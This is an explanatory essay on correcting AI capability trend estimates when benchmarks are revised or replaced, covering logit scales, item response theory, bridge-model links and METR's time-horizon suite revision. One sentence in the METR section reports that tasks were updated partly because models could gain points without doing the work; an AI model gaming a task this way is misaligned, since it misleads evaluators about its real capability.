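# Correcting AI capability trend estimates when benchmarks change across model generations

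## Why a capability trend breaks when the benchmark changes

A capability trend is an estimate of how fast AI systems improve. To produce one, an analyst plots models' benchmark scores against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope is the rate of progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred mathematics problems and their answer key. Forecasters usually extend such a line to predict when AI will reach some level of skill, and people who claim that progress has sped up or stalled usually point to a bend in it.

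A benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability. In scores published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, none of three maths tests covers the whole range from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 91% on the competition problems, so analysts needed a harder set, FrontierMath, to measure further progress. GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath.

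In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a task as best at distinguishing AI models when its difficulty is close to their ability. A task that every model solves, or that none solves, doesn't show which model is better. As models improve, more of a fixed task set becomes too easy to distinguish them. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years before it saturates, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. A five-year trend therefore has to combine several benchmarks, and problems arise where one replaces another.

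### What a score contains

A score can be written as

Y = h(θ, protocol) + error

Y is the score and θ (theta) is the model's capability, which nobody observes directly. The protocol is everything about how someone runs and scores the model, including the prompt, the software and tools around it, the token budget (a limit on how much text it may produce), the number of attempts, and the grader. The function h converts capability under that protocol into a score, and it is specific to one version of one benchmark. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, gives a longer form of this equation and treats it as a list of what must stay fixed before a trend in Y can count as a trend in θ. If h and the protocol stay fixed and the errors average out, a rise in Y can only come from a rise in θ. A new benchmark version has a new h, so the same model gets a different score.

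This happened in public in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, a private firm, publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten benchmarks. OpenAI was just then releasing GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September, on the version then in use, both models stood at 61, according to the firm's notes as Willison (2026) quoted them. A day later Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, on which Astra led Sol by 4 points. On version 4.3, within the same week, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the lead at 6. So the step from one OpenAI generation to the next was worth 0, 4 or 6 points depending on the version. (Not all of that need come from the choice of tests. Astra's score on one component, a document-reasoning test called GDP.pdf, itself moved from 33.2% to 31% between the two announcements.)

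The level of the index moved even more. Claude Opus 5 led the index in early August with a score of 63, but the same model scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's version 4.3. A month-by-month plot of the best published score would have shown the frontier falling from 63 to 53, even though it had risen to 66 on the old version, with Claude Fable 5.1.

A new version also moves different models by different amounts. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth when version 5 came out in late October. About 60% of the new version consists of private questions or questions with withheld answers, so one possible explanation is that the old version overstated the ability of models whose developers had prepared for its public questions. Pearl also cites the physicist Stephen Hsu's view that Chinese laboratories have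 neglected mathematics and science, in which case the new mix of tests exposed a real difference in ability. The ranking alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, adding a single number to all the new scores would not restore the old ones. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, checks the index version before updating any score in his gallery of models, which is a sensible minimum for anyone who keeps a series like this.

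### Revision, replacement and change of protocol

A revision changes part of a benchmark and keeps the rest. The maintainers correct wrong answers, drop broken tasks or add new ones. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, revised its task suite in this way. Many of the old tasks usually remain, so an analyst can use them to compare the versions.

In a replacement, a different test takes over. MMLU-Pro replaced the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and Costa points out that the two differ in their selection of questions, their answer options and the reasoning they demand. Artificial Analysis replaced a banking test in its index with AutomationBench-AA, which covers business workflows from finance to human resources. The old and new tests may share no tasks, and the analyst first has to argue that they measure the same capability. If they don't, converting scores from one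 to the other won't mean much.

A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show which of these has happened. Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line, went from version 2.1 to 4.0 in the September index. The new version has harder tasks, recalibrated time and compute allowances, and better instructions and checking. The version number suggests a revision, but I would not join scores from the two versions on that basis.

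A benchmark's protocol can change while its tasks stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers for its index in August 2026, scores rose slightly. The effect can also be very large. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36% on OTIS Mock AIME in its standard setting and 78% when allowed 32,000 tokens for reasoning. A series that used the standard setting for older models and the reasoning setting for newer ones would make that whole difference look like progress.

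Such a shift can happen without anyone announcing a new version. Artificial Analysis currently caps models without a reasoning mode at 16,384 output tokens and allows reasoning models the maximum their developers permit. This rule stays the same from year to year, but the token budget for reasoning models grows with each generation.

A change of protocol and a replaced test need different corrections. After a change of protocol, an analyst can often rerun the old models under the new rules, if they are still available. This doesn't help when the test itself is replaced, because the analyst then needs models scored on both tests. In practice, the two kinds of change also occur together. Version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index, for example, dropped one saturated test, added two others, corrected an answer key and changed the grading.

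### Logits, errors and item response theory

The logit converts a proportion p, such as the share of tasks solved, into an unbounded number, logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The conversion is useful because percentages compress differences near the ends of the scale. An increase from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.2 logits, while an increase from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of failures, is a gain of 0.75. When a model line improves steadily, its percentage scores must flatten as they near 100%, which an analyst could mistake for a slowdown, but the trend can stay straight in logits. Claude Sonnet 4.5's jump from 36% to 78% is a gain of 1.8 logits. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit and need separate treatment.

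Measurement error is the part of a score that does not come from capability, and it may be random or systematic. Random error is the variation that would appear if the model were tested on another sample of similar tasks or attempted the same tasks again. For a proportion p over n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), so a model that solves 90% of 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 percentage points, or about a third of a logit. Adding tasks reduces random error, but systematic error pushes scores in one direction however many tasks there are. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, raises scores, while a faulty answer key can lower them. Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults similar to these in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. A systematic error that is constant in logits does not change a slope fitted in logits, because it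 shifts the whole line equally. One that grows with each generation of models adds to the slope and looks like progress.

Item response theory comes from the analysis of school and aptitude tests. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task is σ(θ − b), where θ is capability, b is the task's difficulty, and σ is the inverse of the logit, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one two logits above it succeeds 88% of the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, with score = σ(α(θ − D)), and the Epoch Capabilities Index builds on this formula. D is the benchmark's overall difficulty, and α is its slope, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Taking the logit of both sides gives a straight line, α(θ − D). This is a concrete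 version of h, and a new test can change D, α or both. The formula assumes that one number can represent a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but assume for simplicity.

### Six models and two tests

A small invented example shows how the trend breaks. Six models appear at equal time steps, t = 0 to 5, and true capability rises by exactly 1 logit per step. Test A is the old benchmark, and test B, its replacement, is about two logits harder. Both tests have a slope α of 1, and every score includes a little random error. Models 2 and 3 took both tests.

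| Model (t) | Test A, logits | Test A, % | Test B, logits | Test B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 52 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 71 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.2 | 90 | 0.3 | 57 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 94 | 0.9 | 71 |
| 4 | – | – | 2.1 | 89 |
| 5 | – | – | 2.9 | 95 |

Suppose an analyst combines the A scores for models 0 to 3 and the raw B scores for models 4 and 5 into one series: 0.1, 0.9, 2.2, 2.8, 2.1, 2.9. The least-squares slope is the sum of (t − 2.5) × score, divided by the sum of (t − 2.5)². That gives 9.1/17.5 = 0.52 logits per step, about half the true rate.

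The shape of the series is also misleading. Scores appear to plateau between model 3 (94%) and model 5 (95%), although capability grew by two logits. Fitted alone, A gives a slope of 0.94 over its four models and B gives 0.90 over its four. Both are close to the true slope, so nearly all of the error comes from joining the two sets of scores.

Here the join biases the slope downwards because the newer test is harder. This is probably the most common case, since people replace a benchmark when it has become too easy for models. Other changes bias the slope upwards. If the newer models had also switched to long reasoning, with a gain like Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1.8 logits, the two errors would have nearly cancelled, and the raw series would have looked sound despite containing both.

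### When no model took both tests

The example can be repaired because Models 2 and 3 have scores on both tests, which show how much harder B is. Real records often lack such models. Developers stop reporting old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, the benchmarks on which Indian models have their strongest results. It adds that a developer may leave out a score for reasons of cost or strategy, so a missing score does not prove that a benchmark is saturated. Older models may also have been withdrawn before the new test existed.

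So delete the B scores of models 2 and 3. At the join there now remain model 3's 2.8 on A and model 4's 2.1 on B, a drop of 0.7. Leaving random error aside,

−0.7 = (progress from model 3 to model 4) − (extra difficulty of B)

B is harder by 1.7 logits if progress was 1 logit, and by 0.7 if there was no progress. Any pair of numbers with the same difference fits the scores exactly. For the whole series, adding a correction d to the two B scores changes the fitted slope to 0.52 + 0.23d. Statisticians call d unidentified because it can't be determined from the scores. Larger tests would not help, since ten thousand tasks in each would only measure the drop of 0.7 more precisely.

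The formula of Ho and colleagues has the same gap. Adding one constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged. This is harmless while shared models or shared tests connect all the data, because the analyst can set one benchmark's difficulty to zero without changing the distances between models. But if old models took only old tests and new models only new ones, the analyst can add a different constant to each group's capabilities and difficulties without worsening the fit. The distance between the groups, which is the progress the trend was supposed to measure, can then take any value.

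One way to estimate the difficulty of test B is to extend the line from test A to the dates of models 4 and 5 and measure how far their scores fall below it. This assumes that progress continued at its old pace. If progress had slowed, the estimate would count the slowdown as part of B's difficulty.

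## Linking an old benchmark to its replacement

To find out how much harder test B is, an analyst needs either models that were run on both tests, or tasks that appear in both. The analyst uses these to estimate a link, a function that converts scores on one test to the scale of the other. The steps are to choose the common models or tasks, choose a scale for the scores, fit the link, check it, and then convert the scores.

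### Common models and common tasks

Bridge models have scores on both tests. In the six-model example, these are models 2 and 3, and each scores 1.9 logits lower on B than on A. A model's capability is the same on both tests, so it cancels out of the difference, leaving the extra difficulty of B plus random error. This works only if the evaluator ran the model in the same way both times. Running a model on A without a reasoning mode and on B with one would make B look easier than it is.

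A bridge model's ability also has to fall within the range that each test can measure. GPT-4 has scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, but it would be a poor bridge between them because it solved only 1% of the OTIS Mock AIME problems. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises a score of 1% by 0.7 logits, and one fewer lowers it to 0%, which has no finite logit.

Common tasks can link two tests even when no model took both. Suppose again that models 2 and 3 have no B scores, so the analyst sees only a drop of 0.7 logits from model 3's A score to model 4's B score. Suppose also that 100 tasks appear in both tests, and that model 3 solves 50 of them and model 4 solves 73. Model 4 leads by 1 logit on those tasks, so progress was 1 logit and B is 1.7 logits harder than A. With 100 tasks the estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 logits, so a handful of shared tasks would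 be too few. The shared tasks must also keep the same difficulty relative to the other tasks. If they have leaked into the training data of newer models, model 4 will solve too many of them, and the analyst will overestimate both its progress and the difficulty of B.

### Fitting the link

Let g stand for the scale on which the analyst expresses scores, such as the logit. The mean link adds one constant to every score on the new test:

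converted score = g(new) + d

Here d is the average of g(old) − g(new) over the bridge models. In the example d is 1.9, so the B scores of models 4 and 5 become 4.0 and 4.8 on A's scale. The full series is then 0.1, 0.9, 2.2, 2.8, 4.0, 4.8, and its least-squares slope is 16.7/17.5 = 0.95 logits per step. The slope of the raw series was 0.52, and the true rate is 1.

The mean-and-spread link allows for the possibility that one test pulls the models further apart than the other:

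converted score = m(old) + [s(old)/s(new)] × [g(new) − m(new)]

The m's are the bridge models' average scores on each test, and the s's are the standard deviations of those scores. A model one standard deviation above the bridge average on the new test receives a converted score one standard deviation above the bridge average on the old test. Models 2 and 3 are 0.6 logits apart on both tests, so the ratio of the standard deviations is 1 and the result is the same as with the mean link.

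That extra flexibility makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. If model 3 had scored 1.1 on B instead of 0.9, a difference that chance could easily produce on a test of 100 tasks, the mean link would give a trend of 0.93, hardly different from before. With the mean-and-spread link, the ratio would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which would shrink every difference measured on B by a quarter and give a trend of 0.82. When there are two bridge models and they are close together, the spread is mostly noise, so it is safer to assume that the ratio is 1.

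The regression link fits a straight line through the bridge models:

g(new) = α + β g(old) + error

Here α is the line's intercept, not the benchmark slope in Ho and colleagues' formula, and β is the new benchmark's slope in that formula divided by the old one's. When β = 1, the new test moves every model by the same amount, and the mean link is enough. The new test stretches the differences between models when β is above 1 and compresses them when it is below 1. To put a new score on the old scale, the analyst inverts the line to get g(old) = (g(new) − α)/β.

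If models improve by r units a year on the old scale, they improve by βr units a year on the new one, whatever α is. An error in α therefore creates a false step where the two series join, while an error in β distorts the growth rate estimated from the converted scores. The effect of an error in β grows with distance from the bridge models, and that distance is hard to avoid. In the example, the highest B score in the bridge is 0.9, while the scores that need converting are 2.1 and 2.9.

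### How the scale changes the link

These linking methods all average and subtract scores, which makes sense only if a difference of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that a plain average over questions lacks this property. Because questions differ in difficulty, the average ranks the models but does not measure how far apart they are. Estimates from item response theory lie on a logit scale with a constant unit, provided the theory correctly describes how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

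The choice between percentages and logits can decide whether a new test appears to stretch the differences between models. Between models 2 and 3, the score on test A rises by 4 percentage points, from 90% to 94%, and the score on test B rises by 14, from 57% to 71%. In percentages, β is above 3. In logits, both rises are 0.6 and β is exactly 1. The two values differ because test A is close to its ceiling, where percentages compress the differences between scores.

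Costa found the same effect in real scores. For six models that took both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the regression slope was 0.976 in logits, 1.043 in probits (a similar conversion based on the normal distribution), 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in the logarithm of the score. MMLU-Pro therefore roughly doubles the distances between models when scores are measured in logarithms, but leaves them almost unchanged in logits. Logits and probits suit scores with a floor and a ceiling, so their slopes deserve more trust, though Costa adds that this alone does not make either of them correct.

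An analyst should choose the scale before fitting the link, based on the nature of the score itself. Choosing whichever scale makes β equal 1 would hide a real difference between the tests.

### Noise in the old scores

Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, treats the scores on the horizontal axis as exact. Old benchmark scores are not exact. A model that was lucky on the old test lies too far to the right on the plot, and an unlucky one too far to the left. If the new scores do not share that luck, the points spread out sideways without spreading upwards, and the fitted line is too flat. With many bridge models the fitted slope approaches λβ, where λ is the attenuation ratio:

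λ = V/(V + N)

V is the variance of the bridge models' true scores on the old test, and N is the variance of the noise in their measured scores. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and the noise has one of 0.25. Then λ = V/(V + N) = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, and a true slope of 1 appears as 0.8. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead, λ would be 0.97 and the estimated slope would be nearly correct.

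The direction of the bias in a trend depends on which regression the analyst uses to convert scores. If the analyst regresses new scores on old and then inverts the line, the conversion divides by a slope that is too small, so the newest models get converted scores that are too high and growth looks too fast. Regressing old scores on new makes growth look too slow. The mean-and-spread link falls between them (its slope is the geometric mean of the other two) and is right on average when both tests are equally reliable. If the two regressions give similar trends, attenuation is not a serious problem.

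The textbook correction is to divide the fitted slope by λ. It assumes that the errors in the old and new scores are unrelated, and this fails when the two tests share tasks. A model that happens to be good at a particular shared task gains from it on both tests. With C for the covariance of the two errors, the fitted slope approaches

(βV + C)/(V + N)

If V stays at 0.25, N at 0.0625 and β at 1, but C is 0.05, as it might be if most tasks were common to both tests, the fitted slope is 0.96, which is almost correct. Dividing it by 0.8 gives 1.20, which is 20% too high. An analyst with overlapping tests therefore has to estimate C before correcting the slope, for instance by drawing repeated random samples of tasks and recalculating both scores each time.

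### METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite and published old and new results side by side. It reports a 50% time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To find it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to that length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Horizons have grown exponentially, so the natural scale for linking the two suites is the base-2 logarithm, on which one unit is one doubling.

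The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily gain points without doing the work. That left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

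METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the agent software, and others had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR's comparison table gives both the old and new horizons for seven models.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
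|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for the oldest models fell and those for newer models rose, so the new suite shows faster growth. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which makes the growth rate about a quarter higher. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth over a full year from tenfold to 17-fold. Some other sources of uncertainty have smaller effects. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about the human task times changes the doubling time by less than 10%. People also use these growth rates to forecast artificial general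 intelligence. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong forum post about the new release, put growth at about ten times a year and took this to suggest a median of three years until then.

Mixing values from the two suites can give a doubling time that matches neither. GPT-4 0314 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released 986 days apart. Between them, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes on the old suite, which is 5.74 doublings, or one every 172 days. On the new suite it rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.51 doublings, or one every 151 days. Combining the old value for GPT-4 with the new one for Claude Opus 4.5 gives log₂(320/5.4) = 5.89 doublings, or one every 167 days. This mixed estimate reflects only about a fifth of the change in doubling time between the old suite and the new one.

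METR states that its trend since 2019 mixes the suites in this way, using horizons from the old suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and from the new suite for later models. The resulting doubling time is 196 days, the same as before the revision. This is weak evidence that the revision did not change the long-run trend, because the earliest points kept their old values.

All these values predate a correction made in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's did not change, the two-point doubling time on the new suite would lengthen from 151 to 159 days, removing more than a third of the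 difference between the suites.

### Fitting and checking a link between METR's suites

The seven pairs are enough to test the links. The average change on the logarithmic scale is close to zero, and the mean link multiplies old horizons by 0.96. Applying it to the old series would lower every point by 4% and leave the doubling time at 165 days. The mean link completely misses the effect of the revision because decreases in the shortest horizons nearly cancel increases in the longest.

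A regression on the same pairs gives β = 1.26. Since the growth rate on the new scale is β times the rate on the old one, this predicts a doubling time of 165/1.26 = 131 days, which matches METR's figure. The match is partly luck, because METR fitted its two trends to slightly different sets of models. Regressing in the other direction and inverting gives 1.28, so attenuation hardly matters. The line can also convert horizons that METR had not re-estimated by January. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes on the old suite, would have a horizon of about 230 minutes on the new one. This estimate is rough, since the seven models' horizons typically differ from the line by a factor of 1.3.

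The regression link rests on less evidence than seven independent models would provide, because two of the seven are versions of GPT-4. The stretch in the link (a slope above 1) comes almost entirely from the contrast between those two and the 2025 models, and two versions of one model are not independent evidence of how the new suite affects weak models in general. Without them, the slope through the other five models is 1.03, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.5, so those five are consistent with a uniform upward shift of about 23%. There is also no bridge model between 8.5 and 56 minutes.

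Suppose OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 0314 before METR could run it on the new tasks. A regression on the other six pairs predicts a new horizon of 2.3 minutes for it, but METR measured 3.5. The two-point doubling time would be 139 days with the predicted value, compared with 151 with the measured value and 167 with the unconverted old value. The link overcorrects by 12 days, nearly as large an error as the 16 days from not converting, because the only remaining model at the low end is GPT-4 1106, whose horizon fell more between the two benchmarks. An analyst who converts scores with a link should run this check on every bridge model, leaving out whole generations as well as single models.

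The suites need a link even though both report horizons in minutes of human time, because human time is only an approximate guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. Two tasks that take a person an hour may differ greatly in how often a model solves them, so new tasks of the same length can still change a model's horizon. METR says the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. METR also changed its evaluation software at the same time, but that is not the main cause of the differences. With the old software used for both suites, the new tasks lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6, raised o3's from 94 to 116, and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 56.

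*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the low end. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The two GPT-4 versions in the table have horizons within that flat range on both suites. A fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 is more than a halving, but it would be a small step on Fithian's scale of difficulty. Part of the stretch between the suites may come from using minutes as the unit.

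METR also notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak evidence that the two estimates agree because, as METR points out, the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites have many tasks in common, so their estimates share much of their error and should differ by less than the interval allows. A proper test would resample the shared tasks for both suites together and look at the spread of the difference between the two doubling times.

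### How much seven bridge models can establish

In an August 2026 preprint, Costa fitted the same kind of line to seven models measured on both METR suites. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), and he concluded that a constant shift does not represent the revision well. He does not list the pairs he used. He took METR's values in August, after the March correction had lowered recent horizons, which may be why his slope is below the 1.26 from the January table.

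Costa's interval just excludes 1, so there is some evidence for a stretch, but it is weak. Applied to the trend, the interval would change the old doubling time of 165 days to between 119 and 162 days. When he left out one model at a time, he found slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. This range may make the slope look more stable than it is. If his seven models include both versions of GPT-4, as METR's table does, then when either one is removed, the other would keep the fitted line from moving much.

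He also acknowledges that least squares treats the old horizons as free of error. METR's published intervals, read as 95% intervals, imply a typical error of 0.56 doublings in the old horizons. The spread among the seven models is 2.1 doublings, so the attenuation ratio is about 0.93, and the textbook correction would raise Costa's slope from 1.21 to 1.30. However, if the errors on the two suites were independent and as large as the intervals imply, the points would scatter around the line by about 0.86 doublings. The actual scatter in the January pairs is 0.37. Much of the error must therefore be common to both suites or to all the models, and neither kind flattens the line in the way the correction assumes. The slope probably needs a smaller correction, or none.

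The comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro is even weaker. In logits, the slope of 0.976 is close to 1, but its interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the new test might compress differences by a fifth or stretch them by a sixth. Costa calculated each comparison's power, the chance that it would detect a difference from a slope of 1 as large as the one he observed. It was 63% for the METR suites and 6% for the two exams. With six or seven models, a comparison reaches 80% power only when the slope differs from 1 by about 25%. To detect a 10% difference, an analyst would need about 31 bridge models for METR's suites and 23 for the exams, if noise and spread stayed the same.

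Hardly any benchmark has that many bridge models, but adding models is not the only way to gain precision. The standard error of the slope is

s/(s_x √(n − 1))

where s is the scatter around the line, s_x is the standard deviation of the bridge models' old scores, and n is their number. Doubling the spread of the old scores helps as much as roughly quadrupling the number of models. Costa makes the same point when he warns that a bridge chosen to span the old score range could need a very different number of models. His figures of 23 and 31 are estimates for bridges that nobody designed.

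### Choosing bridge models before they disappear

Evaluators should run old models on the new test before developers withdraw them, choosing models from across the whole range of old scores. Models at the two ends of the range help most in estimating the slope. A few in the middle are also necessary, because a straight line can fit two clusters well even if the true relation curves between them. METR's seven pairs have this weakness. The models should also come from several developers, so that one company's training methods do not determine the link for everyone.

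The newest models are the easiest to get and the ones people most want to test, so an unplanned bridge will usually consist of recent models with high scores. Older models may be retired before anyone runs them on the new benchmark. METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks with its old software before OpenAI retired them. Models with openly published weights avoid this problem, since anyone who has kept a copy can run it years later, and Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of them at every revision. METR could assemble such a panel, as it measured DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on the old suite in 2025.

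The time each evaluation takes limits how many models an evaluator will rerun. METR makes six attempts at each task and needs at least one to two weeks per model, so rerunning 31 models one after another to link two benchmarks would take months. Keeping task-by-task results reduces this work. If the protocol has not changed, an old model needs to attempt only the new or rewritten tasks, which were 113 of the 228 in METR's revision. If a model no longer exists, its stored results on the unchanged tasks can still be compared with newer models' results on those tasks. This comparison needs no link between the benchmarks, but it leaves out the hard new tasks that were the reason for the revision.

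METR's task suite already needs another link. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In November it published a further update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with open-ended ones such as designing a new AI evaluation for METR's staff to judge. The longer tasks extend the old scale, so a link in log-minutes may work for them. The open-ended tasks are closer to a new test, and models might rank differently on them, which no choice of α and β can correct.

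The newest models will be of little use for linking the 1.1 suite to these tasks, because METR considers any horizon above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The link will have to use somewhat older models whose horizons are well below 16 hours but that can still solve a fair share of the new tasks.

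## Placing many benchmarks on one capability scale

A single link covers the range of two tests, but a trend over several years usually involves more than two, so an analyst can join links end to end. Suppose a third test, C, follows test B in the six-model example, and two newer models, 6 and 7, appear. The table gives the relevant scores in logits.

| Model (t) | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
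| 2 | 2.2 | 0.3 | – |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.9 | – |
| 4 | – | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | – | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 6 | – | – | 1.9 |
| 7 | – | – | 3.1 |

Models 2 and 3 show that B is 1.9 logits harder than A, and models 4 and 5 show that C is on average 2.0 logits harder than B. C is therefore 3.9 logits harder than A, although no model took both. Adding 3.9 to model 7's score of 3.1 on C gives 7.0 on A's scale, which matches the model's true capability.

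Errors build up along the chain. With 100 tasks per test, each of these links has a standard error of about 0.3 logits. The two errors are independent, so their combined standard error is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.4. A chain of nine such links would have a standard error of 0.9, nearly as much as one step of progress.

Evaluators rarely test models in such a neat order. One model may have scores on four tests and the next on six others, so several chains link an old test to a new one, and each gives a slightly different answer. A joint fit uses all of these chains at once.

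### One curve for each benchmark

Ho and colleagues fit one S-shaped curve per benchmark and one capability per model to the whole collection of scores at once:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(θ_m − D_b))

The subscript m stands for the model and b for the benchmark. (They write capability as C_m instead of θ_m.) A benchmark has a steep slope α_b if its tasks are about equally hard, and a shallow one if it mixes easy and hard tasks.

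Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that have the same difficulty on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but different slopes (α), 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes 2.77/α ECI points, which is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML gives useful scores over a wider range.

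The formula doesn't determine the scale's origin, and it doesn't determine the unit either, because halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues fix both the origin and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit of capability then corresponds to one logit on WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65, so the curve predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. When Ho and colleagues fixed other benchmarks instead, the estimates changed very little.

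The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A penalty on the squares of the parameters, with a strength of 0.1, discourages extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any rise in estimated capability over time comes from the scores.

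The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. The fit uses them to estimate 253 free parameters, so there are about five scores per parameter. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup for each benchmark. Others come from outside leaderboards and developers, whose setups vary. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. With a looser rule, most capability estimates stayed about the same, but more models had implausibly high or low ones.

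The curves predict scores best on benchmarks with plenty of data. They account for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the largest prediction errors come from models with uneven skills.

### Why every benchmark must connect to the rest

Models and benchmarks can be drawn as a graph, with a line from each model to every benchmark it took. If the graph falls into two unconnected pieces, the data can't determine the distance between them on the capability scale. The penalty can hide this problem because it makes the software return one definite answer anyway.

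If we delete the B scores of models 2 and 3 in the six-model example, nothing connects test A to test B. With both slopes held at 1, a small penalty on squared capabilities and difficulties will then shift each of the two disconnected pieces until its values average zero. This subtracts 1.2 from every value in the first piece and 1.67 from every value in the second. Test B now appears half a logit easier than A, when it is really about two logits harder. The capabilities of the six models become −1.1, −0.3, 1.0, 1.6, 0.4 and 1.2, and the fitted trend is 0.41 logits per step. This is even worse than the 0.52 from joining the raw scores, and it comes only from the penalty.

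One shared model is not enough to put two pieces of the data on the same scale when the analyst also has to estimate the slopes. Each piece has its own arbitrary origin and unit, and one shared model fixes only one of them. Two shared models with clearly different capabilities can fix both, but any link based on two models is sensitive to noise. Before fitting, an analyst should therefore check that the data form one connected piece, and that they still do after any one or two models are removed.

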